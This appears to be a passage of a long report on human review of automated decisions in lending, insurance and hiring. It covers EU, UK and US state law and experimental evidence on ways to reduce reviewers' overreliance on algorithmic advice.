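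None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. Under the amended *Art. 113 AI Act*, as published by ai-act-law.eu, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

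Under the Act, systems already in use before the relevant date come under most of these duties only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff training in AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

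### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling, such as a credit score, produced the decision. This brings the test close to the SCHUFA reasoning, though the Act doesn't fix a point at which a score becomes too influential. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

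Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU, where the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. UK companies can generally make solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a health insurer has more to lose than most companies if a court finds that its reviewers had no meaningful involvement.

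The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its draft guidance is more specific and requires the decision-maker to have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and to take into account the data and factors behind the decision, according to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

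In the ICO's case study, the manager glances at "red" candidates before rejecting them, though he has authority to advance any of them. Because he hardly considers the evidence, those rejections look solely automated even though he approves each one. He reads the "green" candidates' applications, so his decisions about them could count as more than solely automated.

Such cases may be common. Keystone Law's *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's main finding, that many employers using automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An employer that wrongly believes a manager made the decision probably doesn't provide the safeguards for solely automated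 decisions.

### California and other American states

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover lending, employment and healthcare services, among other areas, though the underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law. The regulations apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. To show human involvement, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An underwriter who reads only the score would not meet this standard.

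On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if the person can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

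This rule is strong in one respect, because an employer cannot base a dismissal on the output until someone has found support for it. In a dispute over a decision that involved such a system, the employer must also prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system.

The rule also has weaknesses. A manager could check a lateness score against the same faulty clock records that produced it, and would find that they agree. Telling someone to corroborate a conclusion may also lead them to look for evidence that supports it. And the law doesn't define "primarily relies", which National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts will lead to litigation.

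The law doesn't cover rejected job applicants. A 2025 bill of the same name would have covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here!*), but Newsom vetoed it. He called it overly broad and wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Illinois has regulated AI in recruitment since January 2026. Employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate and must disclose its use, but they don't have to provide a human reviewer.

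State laws on health insurance are more specific about who must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The last requirement seems to cover a senior colleague's advice as well as an algorithm's output.

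Neither law would have done much for naviHealth's patients, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

A duty to include a human reviewer may make a flawed system look acceptable. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in 2022, saying that people often can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them. The reviewer may also take the blame for an error she had little chance of catching.

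The objection is stronger because these laws give companies a reason to add a human reviewer even if that person catches no errors. Under Article 22, the UK Act and California's privacy rules, a company with enough human involvement avoids some or all of the duties that come with automated decisions. If a British lender's model wrongly rejects an applicant with no human involved, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the decision under the Act. If a loan officer skimmed the file first, the lender may tell the applicant that a human has already decided.

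The law can make the exemption for human-reviewed decisions harder to qualify for by requiring a competent reviewer with authority to override the system and enough time to read the file. It can also require the company to show that the review catches errors. Existing legal texts only partly impose these requirements.

| Text | Competence | Authority to override | Time | Evidence that review catches errors |
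|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, with training | Yes | "Necessary support" only | Monitoring of the system only |
| UK Act | Added by ICO guidance | Added by ICO guidance | Not in the Act | Not in the Act |
| California privacy rules | Must know how to interpret the output | Yes | No minimum | Not required |
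| California SB 947 | Not stated | Employer can't use an output the reviewer rejects | No minimum | Proof of compliance only |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and clinically competent | Reviewer makes the decision | No minimum | Not required |

Competence and authority are the easiest requirements to write into a law, because an inspector can check them from a licence and a job description, but they are not enough. The doctors who signed Cigna's batches of denials were presumably qualified and entitled to refuse, but they apparently had no time to review the claims, judging by ProPublica's figures. A rule that a reviewer must consider the patient's history implies some minimum time, but a court has to infer how much.

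Requiring companies to show that their reviewers catch errors would answer the objection most directly, because a company whose reviewers caught none could no longer cite them as a safeguard. The GDPR provides a starting point by requiring companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a lender that relies on human involvement should be able to prove that involvement. But it is easier to prove that an officer read the file than that she would have noticed a mistake in the score.

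*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Green's proposal as a shift from human to institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review. Democratic review suits a public agency better than a private lender, but a regulator could require a lender to test its reviewers with seeded cases before it counts them as a safeguard. These tests would also show when a model does better without reviewers, and lawmakers or courts would then have to decide whether applicants are entitled to an accurate decision or to one made by a person.

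## Procedures that change what the reviewer sees and when

A lender, insurer or employer can change a reviewer's screen more easily than it can give her more time. The software can withhold the recommendation until she has judged the file, remove an "expert" badge, list the model's reasons, replace an exact score with a yes or no, or show a warning below the recommendation. Researchers have tested most of these changes as ways to reduce overreliance in general, but none of the experiments below also varied a title or an endorsement by itself. Any claim that a procedure reduces errors caused by authority cues therefore rests on reasoning about why the procedure works.

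Making reviewers disagree more often with a good model can introduce more errors than it corrects, because most of the model's recommendations are right. If the model is right 90% of the time, a procedure that makes reviewers more sceptical improves accuracy only if their acceptance rate for wrong recommendations falls more than nine times as much as their acceptance rate for right ones.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

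In decide-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the recommendation. An underwriter who has written "reject, the payslip names a different employer" can hardly miss that a recommendation to approve contradicts her. Had she seen the recommendation first, she might never have opened the payslip. The procedure therefore helps mainly with errors that come from not looking at the evidence, or from looking at it without taking it in. It does less for a reviewer who notices the mismatch but assumes that the model allowed for it.

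Doctors already used similar interruptions, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Medical researchers call them cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing something else.

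Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over all the meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
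| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI's suggestions were wrong. But total accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. Calculating from the table, we get about 72% correct on those meals when people saw the suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. So part of the benefit came from people relying on the AI less in general.

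The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay. Participants also found the systems with forcing more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, but only when they counted the replacement as well as the ingredient to remove. When they counted only the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about the same amount in cases where the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). A difference between the groups would be a problem for an employer worried about its least diligent reviewers.

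A recorded judgement has a drawback, because the reviewer may cling to it. Take an underwriter who is right on 75% of files and a model that is right on 90%, with independent errors. Over 1,000 files, they disagree 75 times when she is right and 225 times when the model is. Let $x$ be the share of the 75 in which she keeps her own answer, and $y$ the share of the 225 in which she does. She does better than by accepting everything only if

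$$75x > 225y, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x > 3y.$$

The reviewer has to be at least three times as likely to stick to her judgment when she is right as when she is wrong.

People may fall well short of that. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all participants answer difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test before showing them advice from GPT-4o. Among those who got plain advice that differed from their own answer, 44% kept their answer when the advice was wrong and 34% when it was right. An underwriter with those habits would correct 33 files and introduce errors in about 77. This is only an illustration, since the participants were online workers on an unfamiliar task, and the 44% includes people whose first answer was also wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped, but it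 does show that overreliance was still common among people who decided first.

Tests with loan specialists have been less encouraging than the one with meals. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 149 American loan specialists a mixture of loan applications and AI output. In a random tenth of cases, the specialists saw the AI output before the application. In a separately chosen random tenth, they did not have to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the second piece of information. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions or final estimates. But a tenth of the AI-assisted decisions is only about 600, too few to rule out a difference of around four percentage points in accuracy. The specialists' initial estimate was also a probability, which may commit a person less than "approve" or "reject" does.

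The Colombian loan committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score, but participants who played employers moved their ratings about a third of the way toward GPT-4o's. So the influence of advice on people who decide first varies widely, presumably depending on how much they trust their first view and whether they can adjust it by small amounts.

The main drawback of requiring a first judgement is that the reviewer has to do the whole assessment before getting any help. If that takes 20 minutes and she has 40 files, she will probably start typing in a quick guess to unlock the recommendation. A lender could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgement only on a random sample of files. It would also have the record it needs to measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

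The procedure should fully protect the reviewer's first judgement from an authority cue, because she hasn't yet seen the badge or the endorsement, but it doesn't protect her final judgement. If she fears her manager's reaction to an override, a written record of her own view could help or hurt her, since it shows both that she had reasons and that she knowingly departed from the model.

### Hiding the source and keeping the accuracy

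A more direct approach is to remove the cue. This eliminates authority-cued errors, which by definition are errors that reviewers wouldn't make without the cue. Reviewers will still accept whatever wrong advice they would have accepted from an unnamed source, which may be most of it.

Removing a cue can also remove information, as with a certificate from a demanding tester. The lender should therefore replace the certificate with what it was evidence for, namely how often the advice has been right on similar cases. If $q$ is that measured accuracy and $C$ is the cue, hiding $C$ loses nothing as long as

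$$P(\text{advice right} \mid q, C) = P(\text{advice right} \mid q).$$

Once the reviewer knows how accurate the advice is, a badge such as "Expert Credit Assessment" doesn't help her decide whether to follow it. For a salaried applicant, the screen might replace the badge with "right on 70% of 1,000 comparable applications". An underwriter who knows she is right on 95% of such files would then see that she should usually keep her own answer.

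Deciding which cases count as comparable is difficult. If the lender defines similar cases narrowly, it may have only 50 of them, and an observed accuracy of 70% then has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 1,000 cases the margin is about three points, but the group may mix salaried borrowers with seasonal workers, for whom the model is much less accurate. Accuracy on rejections is even harder to estimate because of the selective labels problem, and the lender may have to use seeded cases or say that it doesn't know.

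Some evidence suggests that people can use a reliability or confidence figure. Skitka's students mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. But when Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low, those participants did no better than others who saw only an explanation. People may stop reading a percentage on the screen.

The label experiments almost test source hiding, but everyone who got advice in Spain's and Gaube's experiments saw some label, and Kapadia and colleagues, who included unlabelled advice, collected ratings and no decisions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to wrong answers from generative AI, describe the effect of an organisation's branding as understudied. The case for hiding the source in lending, claims or hiring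 is therefore an inference from the definition of the error, though a fairly safe one where the cue carries no information.

Some cues are hard to hide. Kapadia's participants preferred the financial planner's style even when they saw no label, so a reader may guess the source from the prose. Removing the medical director's name from a proposed denial doesn't help a reviewer who knows that the director reads the override log. An employer should hide the title but still tell reviewers that the output is automated. Reviewers will struggle to understand a system's limits, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for, if they think a colleague wrote the recommendation.

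### Showing the model's reasons

Seeing an algorithm's reasons might help a reviewer recognize when to disagree with it, and the best evidence for this comes from lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. Overall, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the gain varied among the four combinations.

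In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview in Arizona State University's ASU News, Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, explains that seeing the rationale changed which recommendations evaluators rejected but hardly changed how often they disagreed. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. Evaluators who disagreed too much made the results worse.

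Wang and colleagues found that signs that an algorithm contradicted itself prompted evaluators to disagree with it and helped them do so at the right time. For example, a model might recommend rejecting a shopkeeper while listing steady income and a clean repayment record as the factors that mattered most. An evaluator who can see the list has a specific reason to look again. General differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement, but did not improve results.

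Lu says in the interview that the collaboration reduced wrong rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted, but he gives no figures. The researchers varied the information on the screen, although ASU News introduces the study as evidence for encouraging loan officers to evaluate AI critically. Telling officers to be more sceptical is a different intervention, and the finding about excessive disagreement suggests that it could backfire.

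Reviewers may need enough information to check an explanation against. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw explanations. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. With both, they reduced the default rate below the machine's own rate, and gender gaps shrank. Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking, in which evaluators noticed new features of a file and connected them with other overlooked features that could correct the machine's mistake.

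Predictions also became more accurate, which makes it more likely that the lower default rate reflects a real improvement and not just fewer approvals. The two lending papers share two researchers and have similar designs, so they are less independent than papers from separate teams would be.

In a study at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach, people who could see the reasoning behind the advice they got did worse, Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school. Staff decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they got advice from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the others, the advice came from a machine-learning model they couldn't easily interpret, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

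Staff overruled the simple rule more often. They made up stories about why its number was wrong, apparently because they believed they understood it. Where the two models performed about equally well, these overrides led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. People seem more inclined to correct a rule they can follow, whether or not they know anything it leaves out. The loan evaluators instead reacted to a conflict within the model's reasoning. This may be why their overrides were better, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

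Staff in the Tapestry study also had something close to an endorsement of the machine-learning model, because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers think this knowledge, combined with being unable to question the model's workings, made staff readier to accept it. Their deference may have been justified, since colleagues who know the job are well placed to spot a bad model. The researchers didn't vary the colleagues' involvement separately from the type of model, so the size of its effect is unknown.

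Explanations can also worsen overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people who received explanations relied more on both correct and incorrect answers, rated the answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Links to sources, however, were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers. This is probably because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without doing so.

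Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't evaluate its content. If so, an explanation can act much like an authority cue. A lender that wants to show reasons should probably cite the evidence for each one, as in "monthly income $4,200, payslip, page 2", so that the underwriter can check it in a few seconds.

### Replacing a score with two bands

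Giving reviewers less information can also improve their decisions. In what Dreyfuss and Hoong call calibrated coarsening, the reviewer learns only whether a score is above or below a carefully chosen threshold, not the exact score. Someone who used exact scores perfectly would make worse decisions this way, but people make mistakes with exact scores, and the coarser information can offset some of them.

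Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and wrong approvals and wrong rejections cost the same, so the lender should approve anyone above 50%. A loan officer sees nothing in the file that the model hasn't used, but she still averages its score with her own estimate and approves if the result is above 50%. The lender then replaces the score with "above 50%" or "below 50%". She knows that applicants in the upper band repay 80% of the time on average and those in the lower band 30% of the time, so she now averages her estimate with 80% or 30%.

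| Model's score | Officer's own estimate | Average using the exact score | Average using the band | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45%, reject | 55%, approve | Approve |
| 45% | 65% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, reject | Reject |
| 95% | 15% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, reject | Approve |

Showing her a band instead of the exact score corrects her decision on the first two applicants, where the model's score was close to the threshold and her own view outweighed it. It causes a mistake on the third, because she no longer knows that the model's prediction was almost certain. Whether two bands work better than an exact score depends on how many applicants of each kind the lender has, so it has to be tested.

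The natural place for the threshold is the score at which someone who knew nothing else would switch from rejecting to approving. If a repaid loan earns $G$ and a default loses $L$, that is

$$s = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $4,000, the threshold is 80%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that this threshold is close to the best one if moving it slightly barely changes how often reviewers follow the message, and if the cases where they follow the message resemble the cases where they don't. The proof doesn't require knowing which bias the reviewers have, as long as a higher score never makes them less willing to approve.

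The 149 loan specialists had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, after ten for practice, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. They worked through five sets of ten applications in random order, with a different kind of AI output for each set.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% |
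| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Score above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Score above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Score above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The split at 50 did significantly better than every other arrangement. Its advantage over the exact score was 4 percentage points, or 2.9 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Specialists also took about three seconds less per application than with the exact score. The other two splits did no better than having no AI, so simplifying a score helps only if the threshold is in the right place.

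Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model 82% of the time, so experienced specialists with the best display still did worse than the model alone. They had no information that the model lacked, and their main error was giving too much weight to their own reading of the application. The two bands therefore worked largely by getting people to follow a good model more closely, so the experiment tests a remedy for algorithm aversion better than it tests one for automation bias. The accuracy figures combine files where the model was right with files where it was wrong, so they don't show what happened to errors of commission.

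A reviewer with private knowledge might lose more from seeing bands instead of scores. The Chinese loan officers learned things about borrowers' families that weren't in any database. An officer should need less of that information to overrule a score of 51 than a score of 95, but two bands make those scores look the same. The German traffic light addresses this with a yellow band for doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test three bands. The evidence for two bands is also mixed. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention a separate study of online participants checking facts, in which simplifying the AI's output worked no better than showing it in full.

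Reviewers may not want a simpler display. Given a choice at the end, 69 of the specialists chose the exact score, 45 chose the bands and 35 chose no AI. Nobody tested how the bands interact with an authority cue. A bare "yes" looks more like an instruction than "53%" does, so an employer that puts a manager's name beside it could see more errors caused by the authority cue than before.

### Warnings and withheld answers

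The easiest change is to add a sentence telling reviewers that the system can be wrong. In a trial of 400 people, Bo and colleagues compared such a disclaimer, which also reminded people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem, with two more elaborate interventions. Uncertainty highlighting coloured the words to which the language model had assigned a low probability. The "implicit answer" gave reasons for an option without naming it, so that people had to work out which one it supported.

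The advice was wrong half of the time. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

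Highlighting and the implicit answer reduced acceptance of wrong advice the most, but people also accepted less right advice (those decreases could be due to chance). People became significantly better at telling right advice from wrong only with the disclaimer. That is surprising for a single sentence, and there are reasons to doubt it. The researchers tested three changes on the logic questions and, with three definitions of reliance, on a task of guessing how many beans were in a jar. Of the 12 tests of whether people distinguished better, this was the only one with a significant result, which had about a 4% probability of arising by chance. If the tests were independent and none of the changes worked, at least one of the 12 would be significant nearly half the time. Final accuracy on the logic questions also didn't differ significantly between the groups.

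In the bean task, the implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People were therefore less influenced by advice overall but barely better at telling good from bad. Relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the full calculation. Some presumably decided the calculation wasn't worth doing. An underwriter with a queue of files might ignore a cryptic recommendation for the same reason.

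Highlighting doesn't necessarily mark the doubtful claims, because a language model can have high uncertainty about how to word a sentence and low uncertainty about the fact in it, or the reverse. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, which looks more like general distrust than a better sense of where the errors were.

Asking participants how sure they were wouldn't have caught their mistakes. Across the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they handled it correctly. An insurer that sent only low-confidence reviews to a second person could miss many of the worst reviews.

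Participants saw the disclaimer on only four questions, whereas a claims reviewer would see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore warnings that never change. In their research review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures covered. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. The bankers and HR staff whom the Joint Research Centre warned about possible discrimination weren't more selective either. All of Bo's participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether a disclaimer would offset an "expert-validated" badge on the same screen.

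More specific warnings seem to work better, although the evidence is limited. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. A lender could do the same by attaching a note such as "this model often overstates seasonal workers' income" only to seasonal workers' files.

Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of all files, and half of its errors fall in the 5% of files that come from seasonal workers. It is wrong on 20% of those files and about 1% of the rest. Suppose also that a check costs $13 of an underwriter's time, finds half the errors and saves $2,000 for each one it finds. Checking a seasonal worker's file then saves $200 on average, while checking any other file saves about $10, which is less than the check costs. If a note marks the seasonal workers' files, the underwriter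 should check those and can reasonably skip the others. A general warning on every file would not help her choose which ones to check.

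## Procedures that change responsibility, training and checking

A note on seasonal workers' files helps only if the underwriter then opens the payslips. Whether she does depends partly on what her employer holds her responsible for, what her training covered and who checks her work. Researchers have tested several measures of this kind against overreliance on automated advice, but they did not vary whether the advice came with a title or an endorsement. The measures' effect on errors prompted by such authority cues must therefore again be inferred.

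### Answering for accuracy and answering for overrides

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making students in a flight simulator accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced their errors of omission and commission. Both kinds of accountability give students a reason to check the gauges, whereas accountability for speed alone would not.

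Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, reported in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998) that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this comes from a post hoc analysis and may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Telling people they are accountable may also add little when their jobs already depend on their decisions, as most underwriters' jobs do.

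*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%. The difference disappeared among participants whom the researchers had made accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

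Many employers ask reviewers for a written justification of every override. This creates a different incentive from making reviewers answer for accuracy, because those who have to justify only their overrides can avoid all questions by agreeing with the model. Reviewers who answer for accuracy may have to explain any file, including one on which they agreed.

The earlier calculation of when an override is in a reviewer's own interest shows the size of the difference. Suppose a mistaken override and following wrong advice each bring her 100 units of blame, and overriding takes no extra work. She then gains from overriding once she is more than 50% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If her employer holds her accountable for accuracy, and both kinds of blame rise to 150, the threshold stays at 50%. Finding an error now spares her 150 units instead of 100, so she has more reason to look for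 one. If the employer instead leaves blame at 100 but requires her to justify each override, and she dislikes that work as much as 50 units of blame, the threshold rises to 75%. Finding an error then leaves her only 50 units better off, so she has less reason to open the payslip and check, as well as less reason to override.

The effect of accountability also depends on who hears the explanation. According to a research review that Wilkins cites, accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who anticipate a third party's preferences may make worse decisions. If a claims reviewer must explain her overrides to the medical director who endorsed the model, she knows what the director would like to hear,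 so accountability could strengthen an authority cue.

Writing out reasons doesn't seem to improve judgement by itself either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) had people learn to judge cases from several pieces of information, and made some of them justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. This didn't change their accuracy or how they reached their judgements. The task didn't involve an algorithm, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding an "explain your decision" box to a review form will help much.

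### A warning and a reminder of responsibility in hiring

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of responsibility and of a warning on people choosing job applicants. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by clicking past the first screen to an applicant's profile.

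Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Personal responsibility |
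|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Kupfer and colleagues treat more checking as a sign of less automation bias, and by that standard the warning had a partial effect. Warned participants opened significantly more detail pages for the first job, and for the second they spent longer on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly. For the first job, warned participants spent less time on average on the main profile pages than the group with basic instructions (121 seconds against 234), though that difference could be due to chance.

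The warning did not significantly improve participants' choices, but the experiment left little room for a significant improvement. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, copying that list would have yielded at most three suitable people. Participants with basic instructions averaged more than four, so they had probably caught many of the errors already. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least roughly 0.6 of an applicant, which is more than the 0.54 separating the basic-instructions group from a perfect score for the second job.

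People who opened more pages chose better applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49. Checking may have improved their choices, or careful people may both check more and choose better. Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72). However, two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, so the rating partly measures effort.

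The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the choices, even though participants who received it said they felt more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this is because people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated. The result is discouraging for employers, because telling managers that the law makes them responsible is about the cheapest way to comply with it.

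The researchers also varied how much the first screen condensed the data. Half the participants saw one percentage for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with separate ratings spent longer on that screen (181 seconds against 106 for the first job), perhaps because there was more to read. They didn't check more elsewhere or choose significantly better applicants. The researchers nevertheless recommend in the abstract using less condensed data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, which goes beyond these results.

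### Briefings and practice with a failing system

Teaching people about overreliance on automated aids seems to reduce it more than ordering them to check. In the experiment with pairs and individuals in a flight simulator, Skitka also varied the training. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

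This resembles the hiring experiment, in which both the warned group and the responsible group read that they had to verify the ratings, but only the warned group, which had read about errors, checked more. Skitka also added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half the students, but this made no difference.

The briefing cut errors of commission by about a third but had no effect on errors of omission, and the students who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is right if "prevent" means "eliminate". A lender could still consider a one-third reduction worth a short briefing, assuming the effect lasts beyond an afternoon in a laboratory.

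A more demanding kind of training lets people experience the failures. In simulations of industrial process control that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, participants whose aid had failed during training later checked it more. But the effect of such training may be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer errors of omission, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and made as many errors of commission.

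An underwriter who practises on files where the model failed to raise a flag may therefore learn to check unflagged files more carefully but still accept a wrong flag. With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on errors of commission, but it is safer to include wrong approvals, wrong rejections and missing warnings in the practice files.

Practice of this kind can also make trainees trust the model too little. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected people more than its successes did. If half the practice files contain errors and the real model is wrong on one file in fifty, trainees may start to override good advice. The trainer should tell them the model's real error rate, and preferably their own accuracy as well.

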